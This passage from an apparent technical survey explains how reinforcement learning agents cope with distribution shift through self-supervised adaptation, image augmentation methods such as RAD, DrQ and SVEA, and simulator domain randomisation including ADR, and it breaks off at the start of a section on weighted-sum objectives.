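Most of these experiments measure how quickly or how well an agent learns. An auxiliary task can also directly help an agent adapt to a shift, because many auxiliary losses need no reward and can keep training the agent after the robot leaves the simulator. Nicklas Hansen and colleagues used this property in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020). During training, their encoder feeds both a policy head and a self-supervised head. For motor control, the self-supervised head uses the features of two consecutive observations to predict the action taken between them.

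The robot receives no rewards after deployment, but it still has a record of the commands it sent. It compares them with the second head's predictions and keeps adjusting the encoder, while the policy head stays fixed. If dust or new lighting has altered the images, these updates can move the features back towards ones the policy head can use. Hansen and colleagues reported better generalisation in 31 of 36 test environments and also tried the method on a real robot arm.

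This works best against observation shift. Suppose instead that a worn motor turns the wheel only half as far as the robot commands. The images are still accurate, but the second head now mistakes a full command for a half-strength one, and training on that error pushes the encoder to distort a correct view of the aisle. Without a reward, the robot cannot directly detect that its deliveries are getting worse.

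## Data augmentation: altering what the agent has seen

In data augmentation, an engineer alters experience that the agent has already collected, for example by shifting or recolouring the camera images, and trains the agent on the altered copies. Making these copies takes no extra robot time. Augmentation can also add dust to the training images, whereas a robot that adapts after deployment has to encounter dust before it can learn to cope with it. Domain randomisation has a similar purpose, but it varies the simulator itself and so needs access to its settings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two methods at rendering, because augmentation can only change an image after the simulator has produced it.

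### Same situation, different picture

Many agents store their experience in a buffer of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s$ is usually a stack of three or four consecutive camera frames. An augmentation is a function $f(s, \nu)$ with a random parameter $\nu$, such as the distance to shift the image. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition that it should meet:

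$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s,\nu),\, a) \quad \text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } \nu$$

Altering the picture must not make any action better or worse. If that holds, one stored transition gives any number of correct training examples. The agent doesn't know the true $Q$, so the engineer has to use knowledge of the task to judge whether the condition holds.

Mirroring an image usually changes what each action is worth. Suppose that turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 2 when a box is on the left, that these values are swapped when the box is on the right, and that both situations are equally common. An engineer mirrors half of the stored images at random but leaves the actions unchanged. A mirrored image of a box on the left looks like a box on the right, but it still has a value of 10 for turning left. For "box on the right, turn left", the network is therefore trained towards 2 half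 of the time and 10 the other half, so it learns the average, 6. It also learns 6 for turning right, so its values no longer indicate which way to turn.

The remedy is to mirror the action too. If $M$ mirrors the image and $L$ swaps left and right, the condition becomes

$$Q(Ms,\, La) = Q(s, a)$$

This property is called equivariance. Even then the warehouse itself has to be symmetrical, and one-way aisles would spoil it.

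Recolouring is harmless as long as colour doesn't affect the right action. If red labels mark fragile goods and blue labels mark ordinary ones, random recolouring produces identical images that require different actions, and the network can again only average those actions. The problem is worse for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. After recolouring, "fetch the red box" may describe a different box or none at all, so the engineer would have to change the instruction too.

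Ma and colleagues distinguish two uses of augmentation. Mild changes that satisfy the condition, such as small crops, give the agent more data, which speeds up learning. However, they add too little variety to prepare it for a new environment. Strong changes, such as heavy recolouring, simulate differences the engineer expects at deployment, but they may violate the condition and can make training unstable.

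### Shifts, colours and noise

The most successful image change is also one of the simplest. Kostrikov and colleagues pad an 84 × 84 image with 4 pixels on each side, copied from the border, then crop a random 84 × 84 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels. They draw a new shift each time they sample an image from the buffer, and the agent sees unaltered images while it acts.

The motivating experiment used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience, with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Larger encoders did worse without shifts, a sign of overfitting, but all sizes performed about equally well when shifts were added. A year later, *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) described such augmentation as an essential component of several algorithms that learn from images.

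To find out why cropping works, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared ten image changes in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. Their method, RAD, trains an existing algorithm on altered images. A random crop takes an 84 × 84 patch from a 100 × 100 image, which shifts the picture and hides its edges. When they tested these effects separately, most of the gain came from the shift and little from hiding the edges. On some tasks, two extra pixels of room for the shift were enough. They applied the same crop to every frame in a stack, because with different crops a parked pallet truck would appear to jump about and the agent could not judge speed.

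Stronger augmentation is not always better. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of random crops on a simulated running task. As the strength increased, the score rose and then fell.

Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast and hue. Random convolution passes the image through a one-layer network with random weights, which changes the colours but leaves most shapes recognisable. Overlay blends in an unrelated photograph, and cutout covers a random patch. All of these are applied without regard to which parts of the image matter, so a cutout may cover the only box in view. Ma and colleagues describe two remedies. People can mark the regions that matter, or the algorithm can measure how strongly each region affects the agent's decisions and leave the most influential ones unchanged.

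Augmentation also works on plain sensor readings, but the size of the change matters a lot. When Laskin and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the readings of a simulated hopping robot, SAC's average return fell from 2,021 to 19. Multiplying all readings by one random factor, which keeps their signs and proportions, raised the return slightly, from 2,021 to 2,149. In Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, SAC's return on a simulated humanoid rose from 4,072 to 5,464 with much smaller noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.001.

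Part of that increase is probably luck, because Khraishi and Okhrati report the best noise setting for each combination of algorithm and task, chosen from many noise types and six noise rates, with only five or ten runs each. They tested the agents without noise, so the scores measure how well agents learned rather than how well they withstand bad sensors. The noise enters while the agent acts and affects what it does next, so strictly speaking this is not augmentation of stored data. Some variants also perturb the reward or end episodes early.

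### Three ways to use a copy

The simplest way is RAD's: replace the original images with altered ones and leave the algorithm as it is. DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, goes further and averages over several copies. It computes the learning target from $K$ altered versions of the next state,

$$y = r + \gamma\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s', \nu'_k),\, a'_k\big)$$

where the policy chooses each action $a'_k$ after seeing that version. It then fits the value of $M$ altered versions of the current state to this one target:

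$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(Q(f(s,\nu_m),\, a) - y\big)^2$$

Averaging relies on the invariance condition. If all copies have the same true value, differences between their estimates are errors, and averaging cancels part of them. With $K = M = 1$, DrQ differs from RAD only in the choice of image change and settings. Although more copies helped further, they required more computation, so Kostrikov and colleagues used $K = M = 2$ in most experiments.

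The third way is a consistency penalty. DrAC, which Ma and colleagues describe, trains the policy and value function on the original images and uses the altered ones only to penalise disagreement:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big( D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s,\nu))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2 \Big)$$

$J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from recent experience. PPO compares each action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it. Recolouring the image between these two calculations may change the probability even if the policy has not changed, which distorts the comparison. DrAC avoids this by computing $J_{\text{PPO}}$ only on unaltered images. DrAC's penalty is an extra loss on a shared network, so Ma and colleagues count it among the auxiliary tasks.

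### Did the augmentation or the auxiliary task do the work?

CURL, from Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), *CURL*, combined random crops with a contrastive auxiliary loss. It crops every image in a training batch twice. The encoder turns one crop into a query $q$, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other into a key $k_+$. The encoder then has to match the query to its own key among the keys of all images in the batch:

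$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

$W$ is a learned matrix, and the sum includes the correct key. If there are only two keys, with scores of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. To lower the loss, the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes one moment from another and discard the crop's position.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, CURL's median score after 100,000 steps was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, which learns a world model. Srinivas and colleagues concluded that a contrastive objective was the preferable auxiliary task for learning from few samples. But besides adding this objective to plain SAC, CURL also passed the cropped images to the reinforcement-learning loss.

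RAD appeared within weeks and kept only the augmentation. These are the average scores that Laskin and colleagues report after 100,000 steps, out of a possible 1,000:

| Task | SAC on images | CURL | RAD | SAC on true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 811 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 200 | 582 | 828 | 835 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 746 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 616 |
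| Walker, walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 891 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 746 |

Most of CURL's improvement over plain SAC therefore does not require a contrastive loss. The table is weaker evidence that the contrastive loss lowers scores, because scores varied widely between runs (RAD's 826 on the reacher task has a standard deviation of 219) and RAD used random translation instead of CURL's crops on five of the six tasks.

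Li, Shang and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving many self-supervised losses the same augmentation and comparing them with SAC that had the augmentation alone. On the six tasks, 11 of 19 methods with an extra loss failed to beat this baseline, and a few did worse than SAC without any augmentation. No single loss matched RAD or DrQ. The researchers then used an evolutionary search to set the weights for a mixture of several losses, and the best mixture did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, agents without augmentation learned nothing useful, and plain augmentation beat CURL, the mixture found by the search and even DrQ.

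On seven Atari games, by contrast, augmenting the images for the reinforcement-learning loss made the agent worse, while a reconstruction loss clearly helped. Kostrikov and colleagues had reported a large benefit from augmentation on Atari, with DrQ raising a simple agent's median score from 6% to 27% of human level. The two studies used different base agents and different image changes, so neither result is strong evidence about augmentation on Atari in general.

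Augmentation therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the movement tasks. Laskin and colleagues, three of whom wrote CURL, think the contrastive loss can still be useful because it needs no reward. RAD's augmented copies train the encoder only through the reinforcement-learning loss, which carries little information before the first delivery.

### Why recoloured images upset Q-learning

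Small shifts sped up learning, but most stronger changes slowed it down or made it diverge. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces these problems to two causes.

The main problem is the target. Q-learning trains the value of the current state towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which depends on the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that estimate is 10 for the clean image but 6 or 14 after different recolourings. The target for the same transition is then 5.94 or 13.86 instead of 9.9. Training on these targets changes the network's estimates, which are used to compute later targets, so the errors can compound. A classifier doesn't have this problem because recolouring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label.

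The other cause is over-regularisation. The task is already hard to learn from clean images, and if altered images dominate the gradient, the value estimates become less accurate for both clean and altered images.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target $y$ from the clean next state only, and fits both versions of the current state to it:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(f(s,\nu),a) - y\big)^2$$

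SVEA's actor trains only on clean images and gains the invariance through the encoder it shares with the critic. This looks like the opposite of DrQ, which augments the target to make it less noisy. Both can be right because the two methods use different augmentations. A 4-pixel shift hardly changes the estimates, and averaging removes some of the remaining error, but recolouring can change them a lot. SVEA's "clean" images still have random shifts, since Hansen, Su and Wang used DrQ with one copy as their base. DrQ with more copies also became steadier under random convolution, but it took about six times as long to match SVEA.

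A simulated robot arm was trained in one fixed scene and tested in 25 others with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The success rates were:

| Method | Reach, training | Reach, test | Push, training | Push, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

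On the reaching task, naive augmentation lowered performance in training but raised it elsewhere. On the harder pushing task, it lowered both. SVEA kept nearly all the training performance and improved the test results, though it still failed at more than half of the pushes in new scenes.

Augmentation can also make the actor's loss noisy. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the critic's values are the same for all altered copies of a state, the variance of the actor's loss across copies has an upper bound that depends on how much the policy's action probabilities differ between them. The bound is zero if those probabilities are the same for every copy, which is a theoretical argument for a consistency penalty like DrAC's. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that SVEA relies on an assumption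 that in practice limits it to changes in colour and light. The paper's method, SADA, extends SVEA to a wider variety of changes.

### Transitions that never happened

Shifting an image leaves the action, the reward and the outcome as they were. MixReg, another method in Ma and colleagues' survey, invents new data points between existing ones:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

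Here $y$ is a training signal such as the reward or value. If an image of an empty aisle has a value of 4 and one of the packing station has a value of 10, an even blend of the two gets a value of 7, even though it shows a place that doesn't exist. Training on such blends pushes the network towards values that change smoothly between images. This smoothness is an assumption about good value functions, and it may not hold in the warehouse.

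PlayVirtual generates whole sequences of features. It trains one model to predict the next features from the current features and an action, and another to predict backwards. It then picks random actions, runs the first model forwards and the second one back, and trains the encoder and both models to reduce the difference between the final features and the starting ones. This doesn't require knowing what the actions would really have led to. PlayVirtual uses the generated sequences only to improve the features.

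An engineer can also train a generative model on the buffer and let the policy learn from the complete transitions it generates. This is close to the world models that Garau-Luis and colleagues sort under "deriving a model", and it carries the same risk. A shifted image still records something that happened, but a generated transition may show the robot driving through a pallet truck to reach a reward, and value learning will spread that error to every state that leads there. Ma and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had made little use of generative adversarial networks (a kind of image generator) for this purpose, probably because meaningful transitions are hard to generate.

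### Which shifts augmentation can cover

The movement tasks in the RAD table used the same environment for training and testing, so the results show faster learning, not robustness. To test robustness, Laskin and colleagues trained PPO on 100 or 200 levels of three Procgen games and tested it on the full range of levels. In BigFish, random crops raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7 with 200 training levels. With 100 levels, PPO with random crops scored 5.4, which was still better than plain PPO with 200. In Jumper, where each level has a new map, none of the augmentations beat plain PPO's score of 6.0 with 200 levels. Recolouring a map leaves its walls unchanged, so it doesn't help the agent learn to navigate a different map.

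The best augmentation also depends on how the test environment differs from the training one. Random convolution, which hardly helped on the three games and often hurt, did better than cropping on a version of the game CoinRun whose test levels had unfamiliar visual themes. In SVEA's tests on a simulated walker, random convolution scored 760 under new colours, compared with 520 for DrQ. When a video played in the background instead, random convolution scored 612 and DrQ 682, while overlay, which blends other pictures into the training images, reached 819. An engineer who guesses the wrong kind of change may therefore do worse than one who uses only small image shifts.

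In principle, stored data can also cover some shifts that have nothing to do with images, if the engineer knows exactly what will change.

| Shift | What to do with the stored data |
|---|---|
| Observation: dust or new lighting | Alter the images in a similar way |
| Action: a worn motor turns the wheel half as far | Double the logged commands, since the worn motor would need twice the command for the same movement |
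| Reward: energy becomes more expensive | Recalculate the rewards, if the log includes energy use |
| Timing: images arrive late | Pair each action with an older image |
| Task meaning: red labels now mark returns | Recalculate the rewards under the new rule, and leave the colours alone |
| Dynamics: a wet floor | Nothing, without a model of wet floors |

The wet floor is different because the log doesn't show how the robot moves on one. Suppose the robot needs one metre to brake on a dry floor and two on a wet one. Every stored transition shows it stopping within a metre, and an engineer can't change that outcome by cropping the image, recolouring it or painting a puddle on it. Images with painted puddles would even teach the robot that puddles are safe. Correcting the outcome requires a simulator or a learned model of the physics to work out where the robot would have slid.

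## Randomising the simulator

Data recorded on a dry floor doesn't cover how a robot slides on a wet one, but an engineer can simulate this by lowering the friction setting. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for settings such as friction, load, motor strength and lighting at the start of each training episode, and the agent trains under those conditions. The usual goal is sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation runs on a real machine. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) states the underlying assumption: a policy that can handle sufficiently diverse training environments is more likely to work in the real world.

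### Average or worst case?

Domain randomisation maximises $J_{\text{avg}}$, the average return over contexts. Here the context $c$ holds the simulator's settings, and the engineer chooses the distribution $p(c)$, usually a uniform one over some range. This average and the worst case can favour different policies even when there are only two worlds. Suppose policy A drives fast and policy B drives slowly:

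| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Uniform average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | **50** | 0 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | **45** |

Under uniform randomisation, A does better on average, although it fails completely in half of the worlds. If the engineer gave the wet floor a probability above 55%, B would do better on average, so the choice of $p(c)$ also determines which failures the engineer accepts.

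A compromise is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over only the worst share of worlds:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(\pi; M_c) \mid c \text{ is among the worst } 1-\alpha \text{ of worlds for } \pi\,]$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average, with $\alpha = 0.9$ it is the average over the worst tenth, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method, EPOpt, that trains on this objective instead of the ordinary average.

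*Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) compares both augmentation and domain randomisation to the algorithms that build video game levels. Unlike augmentation, randomisation changes the outcomes of the agent's actions. For example, a robot that brakes on a wet floor ends up in places that don't appear in any log recorded on a dry floor.

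### From random colours to random physics

The method first became popular in vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated pictures. For each picture, the simulator randomised the positions and textures of the objects, the textures of the table, floor and robot, the lighting, the number of distractor objects (0 to 10), and the camera's position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. The researchers hoped that the network would handle real images as one more variation.

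On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so the network still fitted the simulator better than reality. A real robot used two of the detectors to pick up objects from cluttered tables and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on real images with other objects in view rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, while adding noise to the images made almost no difference. The detector learned from labelled images and standard motion-planning software moved the arm, so none of this was reinforcement learning.

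*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a simple account of why this works. The image $o(x, e)$ depends on relevant properties $x$, such as where the object is, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its colour. Training minimises the average error over both:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_e\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\,[\,\ell(o(x,e),\, y)\,]$$

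If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, the network does best by ignoring $e$. Recolouring stored images relies on the same condition.

In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomised the simulator's physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied friction, mass, table height and the gain of the motor controller, among other settings. The policy trained only in simulation, yet it performed about as well on the real arm as it had in simulation and tolerated considerable calibration error.

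Unlike colour, physics can change which action is best. The right moment to brake depends on friction, so a policy that learns to ignore friction loses some performance.

### Why memory helps

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models training as a latent MDP. The simulator picks one MDP from a set at the start of each episode, and the agent acts in it for the whole episode without being told which one it is. This is a special kind of partially observable task in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the MDP.

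A memoryless policy has to respond to the same observation in the same way in every world. If a single camera frame doesn't reveal the friction, the robot must choose one braking distance for wet and dry floors alike. A policy with memory can find out which floor it is on. It brakes once at the start, compares the distance it travelled with the command it gave, and then drives accordingly. Suppose the test costs 2 points:

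| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always fast) | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B (always slow) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C (test, then choose) | 98 | 43 | **70.5** | 43 |

C beats both of the others on average and gives up only 2 points in the worst case. A recurrent network can discover the test during training without anyone programming it, because episodes that begin with an informative action tend to end with a higher return. The network thus learns a small learning procedure that runs after deployment. Unlike the self-supervised adaptation in the section on auxiliary tasks, this procedure doesn't update the weights on the robot, but it only works for differences that the policy learned to recognise in the simulator.

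### Automatic domain randomisation and the Rubik's Cube hand

Wide ranges make the task hard at first, and narrow ones may leave out the real world. Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) avoids having to choose a width in advance. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced it at OpenAI to train a five-fingered robot hand. It works as follows:

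1. Every setting starts at a single calibrated value, so at first there is only one world.
2. In ordinary training episodes, the simulator draws each setting from its current range.
3. In test episodes, it fixes one setting at the lower or upper end of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy does.
4. After enough tests at one end, the algorithm averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in.

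The simulated cube was 5.7 cm wide at first. Later in training, Risi and Togelius report, its width ranged from 5.47 to 6.13 cm. The range grew further upwards than downwards, which is possible because ADR adjusts each end separately. People still choose which settings to vary, the thresholds and the step size.

The control policy was a recurrent network trained only in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that it learned during use. In some tests, they erased its memory partway through a simulated run. The hand slowed down and then recovered, as expected if the network had been storing information about the environment it was in.

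OpenAI reported that the real hand solved the cube 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26 face rotations, and 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15. These rates come from only ten trials, so 20% means two successes. They measure how well the hand manipulated the cube, because an existing program worked out the sequence of moves. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, but in these trials sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces.

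Besides randomising the simulator, Akkaya and colleagues rebuilt their model of the finger joints after finding that the simulated and real hands moved differently under the same commands. This calibration improved performance significantly. They also changed the real hand so that its tendons lasted longer. Calibration brings the simulator close to reality, and randomisation covers the remaining error.

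### Choosing the next world

ADR is a curriculum, and simpler ones are common. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that large random changes make training diverge. Its method therefore starts widening all the ranges only after the agent reaches a certain success rate. They widen quickly at first and more slowly as they approach their full size.

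The same idea works for worst-case training. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, define the uncertainty set as all transition functions within a distance $\epsilon$ of the simulator's. Their agents remained fragile when $\epsilon$ was fixed at a small value, while a large value made them overcautious or destabilised learning. Their method starts with a small $\epsilon$ and updates it using two terms, one that moves it towards the target size and one that reduces it in proportion to how much return the policy would lose if $\epsilon$ grew. Across several simulated control tasks, this raised the average return under disturbances by 24.1% compared with fixed or simpler schedules.

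A curriculum can also choose individual worlds instead of the width of a range. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (Yang, Yang and Tang, 2021) repeatedly tests the agent on unused levels of the game CoinRun and adds the ones with the lowest scores to the training set. After 4 million frames on 200 levels chosen this way, the agent solved 61.6% of 600 unseen levels, compared with 61.4% for an agent trained on all 400 available levels for twice as many frames. Training on 200 randomly chosen levels for 4 million frames gave significantly worse results.

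A low score is a poor guide when some worlds are impossible, though. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best policy for the same world:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi; c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; M_c) - J(\pi; M_c)$$

| Warehouse layout | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisles | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Long detour | 2 | 8 | **6** |
| Packing station walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

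A rule that picks the highest regret would send the robot to the detour, where it can still learn something, whereas one that picks the lowest score would keep sending it to the walled-off station. Methods that generate or select worlds this way belong to a field called unsupervised environment design.

Regret is hard to estimate because nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated level. PAIRED (2020) trains a second agent on the same levels and uses the difference between the two agents' returns as the estimate. If the second agent is weak, the estimate can be low even when the first agent still has much to learn from the level. Other methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends this to two-player games, with a separate store for each opponent. As training went on, its method selected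 laser-tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with sharper turns.

Testing the agent in every candidate world is expensive. Active task sampling replaces most of these tests with predictions. In the method of Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, a small network learns from past episodes to predict how badly the current policy would do under given settings. Each round, the algorithm draws 64 times as many candidate worlds as it can train on, and selects the batch $B$ that maximises

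$$\sum_{i \in B} \hat{\ell}_i + \kappa \sum_{i,j \in B} \|c_i - c_j\|^2$$

where $\hat{\ell}_i$ is the predicted loss in world $i$ and $\kappa$ weights the spread of the batch. The second term is essential. If the algorithm simply took the most difficult worlds, more candidates would make the picks more alike, until nearly all of them lay around the single most difficult point. An earlier method without this term collapsed on one task when it chose from only eight times the batch size.

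On three tasks with randomised physics, Qu and colleagues measured the return in the worst tenth of worlds. Their method beat uniform sampling by more than 8% on every task and by 73% on a lunar-landing game. In that game, they trained with one setting between 4 and 20 and tested from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All methods lost some return outside the training range, but theirs lost the least. The method's predictions depend on similar settings being similarly difficult, which may not hold if, for example, a robot barely fits through one gap but gets stuck in a slightly narrower one.

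### How randomisation goes wrong

Vinitsky and colleagues found that randomising the simulator reduced performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They scaled its friction by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9 and its mass by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. When tested on these ranges, the policy trained on them averaged 3,864, while a policy trained without any variation averaged 5,659. The randomised policy had learned to run well at low friction but did much worse elsewhere.

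Training must have failed to find the policy with the highest average over these worlds, since that policy can't have a lower average than the ordinary one. The average objective lets a policy trade one world against another, but that doesn't explain a lower average. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the result partly to optimisation difficulties. When they changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, the randomised policy became the most robust one they tested. Their agents had no memory, so they couldn't work out the friction and adapt to it. On two other simulated robots, randomisation improved the average from the start, particularly for a one-legged hopper, whose average rose from 1,182 to 2,662.

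The engineer therefore has to choose the range well. A range that is too narrow may exclude real-world conditions, while one that is too wide prepares the policy for conditions that never occur. For example, a memoryless warehouse robot may move very slowly on a dry floor because some of its training floors were icy.

Several methods use measurements from the real machine to fit the distribution of simulator settings, either before training or in alternation with it. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) weighs the time each real measurement takes against the narrower range of settings it may allow. The paper cites earlier work in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved an agent trained with randomisation on a pendulum. It also cites a finding that simply pushing the simulated robot with random forces can compete with methods that adapt during use.

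The training objective gives no guarantee if the real world is even slightly outside the randomised range. *SPiDR* (2025) proves this for safety limits with an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality and the policy trained on them is still unsafe. For a similar example, suppose the warehouse allows a collision on at most 1% of trips. In every simulated world, a short cut leads to a collision on 0.9% to 1% of trips, so the policy with the highest return takes it. If the real figure is 1.1%, the robot breaks the rule, although the simulators were almost right. Maximising return tends to push a policy up to the limit, where a small error is enough to cross it.

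### What theory can promise

Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the real-world regret of a policy trained in the randomised simulator, which is the best possible return in the real environment minus the policy's return there. They prove upper bounds on this gap for tasks with $H$ steps, where the gap can be at most $H$.

If the set of simulators is finite and any two of them differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows no faster than $\log^3 H$, because a good policy can quickly tell the simulators apart and then act almost optimally. Without clear differences, or with an infinite set that meets certain smoothness conditions, the bound is about $\sqrt{H}$. For a task of 10,000 steps, $\sqrt{H}$ is 100, so the loss is about 1% of the maximum if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors. These bounds require no data from the real world.

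The assumptions are demanding. The real environment must be one of the simulators in the set, and training must find the policy that performs best on average across them, which in general needs memory. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Without this last condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate, because the robot may be unable to recover from an action it tries. For example, it can test its brakes on a flat floor and carry on, but if it tests them at the top of a staircase, it may fall and be unable to continue.

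Two later papers identify further limits. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound for uniform randomisation grows as $N^3 \log N$ with the number $N$ of candidate simulators, so doubling $N$ multiplies the bound by more than eight. The paper instead studies distributions fitted to data from the real system. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that, as far as the researchers know, all the bounds require a finite set of actions, whereas most robots' motors accept a continuous range of commands. The theory explains why randomisation can work, but engineers can't yet use it to certify a particular walking robot.

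### Legged and humanoid robots

Walking robots now use randomisation routinely. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) lists typical ranges for a four-legged robot:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times the standard value |
| Motor strength | 0.9 to 1.1 times the standard value |
| Payload | 0 to 5 kg |
| Gravity | 9.41 to 10.21 m/s² |
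| System delay | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
| Push from outside | Up to 1 m/s in either direction |

Gravity on Earth varies far less than this, so that range presumably stands in for errors the simulator doesn't model.

*Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a legged robot to explore mazes, varies even more. Besides varying the robot's body, the ground and the motors, it distorts the measured terrain height with noise, tilts and delays of up to 60 milliseconds. It also shifts the robot's estimate of its own position by up to 20 cm, the width of one cell in the map it keeps in memory. Together these changes cover shifts in observations, actions, dynamics and timing, but they don't prepare the robot for a new reward or for labels that change their meaning.

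*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains on about a thousand simulated bodies, including humanoids, and uses the same final randomisation ranges for all of them. A coefficient that starts at 0 multiplies every range. It rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot stays upright and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 m/s, and falls by 0.01 otherwise. A robot therefore needs at least 100 successful episodes to reach the full ranges, and it learns to walk under simple conditions first. Unlike ADR, this rule moves all the ranges together, towards preset limits.

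Language models can propose those limits. *DrEureka* (2024) gives a model a description of the task, such as running forward at 2 m/s on varied terrain, and a list of settings that includes friction, added mass, motor strength and pushes. The model replies with a range for each. Its general knowledge may include the fact that outdoor ground varies in friction, but not which values this particular robot can handle. DrEureka therefore first tests an initial policy in simulation to find how far each setting can change before the policy fails, and includes the results in the prompt. The paper compares this with prompts that gave no ranges and with prompts that gave only the full span of values tested.

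## Weighted sums: turning several objectives into one

Randomising friction can prepare the warehouse robot for a wet floor, but someone still has to decide how much battery charge a faster delivery is worth. Such trade-offs are common in practice. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose operators want it to do its task well, quickly, and with little energy and wear. The usual approach is to multiply the score for each goal by a weight and add the results. Turning several objectives into one number, by this or any other formula, is called scalarisation.

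Garau-Luis and colleagues classify scalarisation under heuristics, their category for human-made rules. This fits because a person picks the weights. Any ordinary algorithm can then maximise the sum, but it doesn't check whether the weights express what the person wanted.

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

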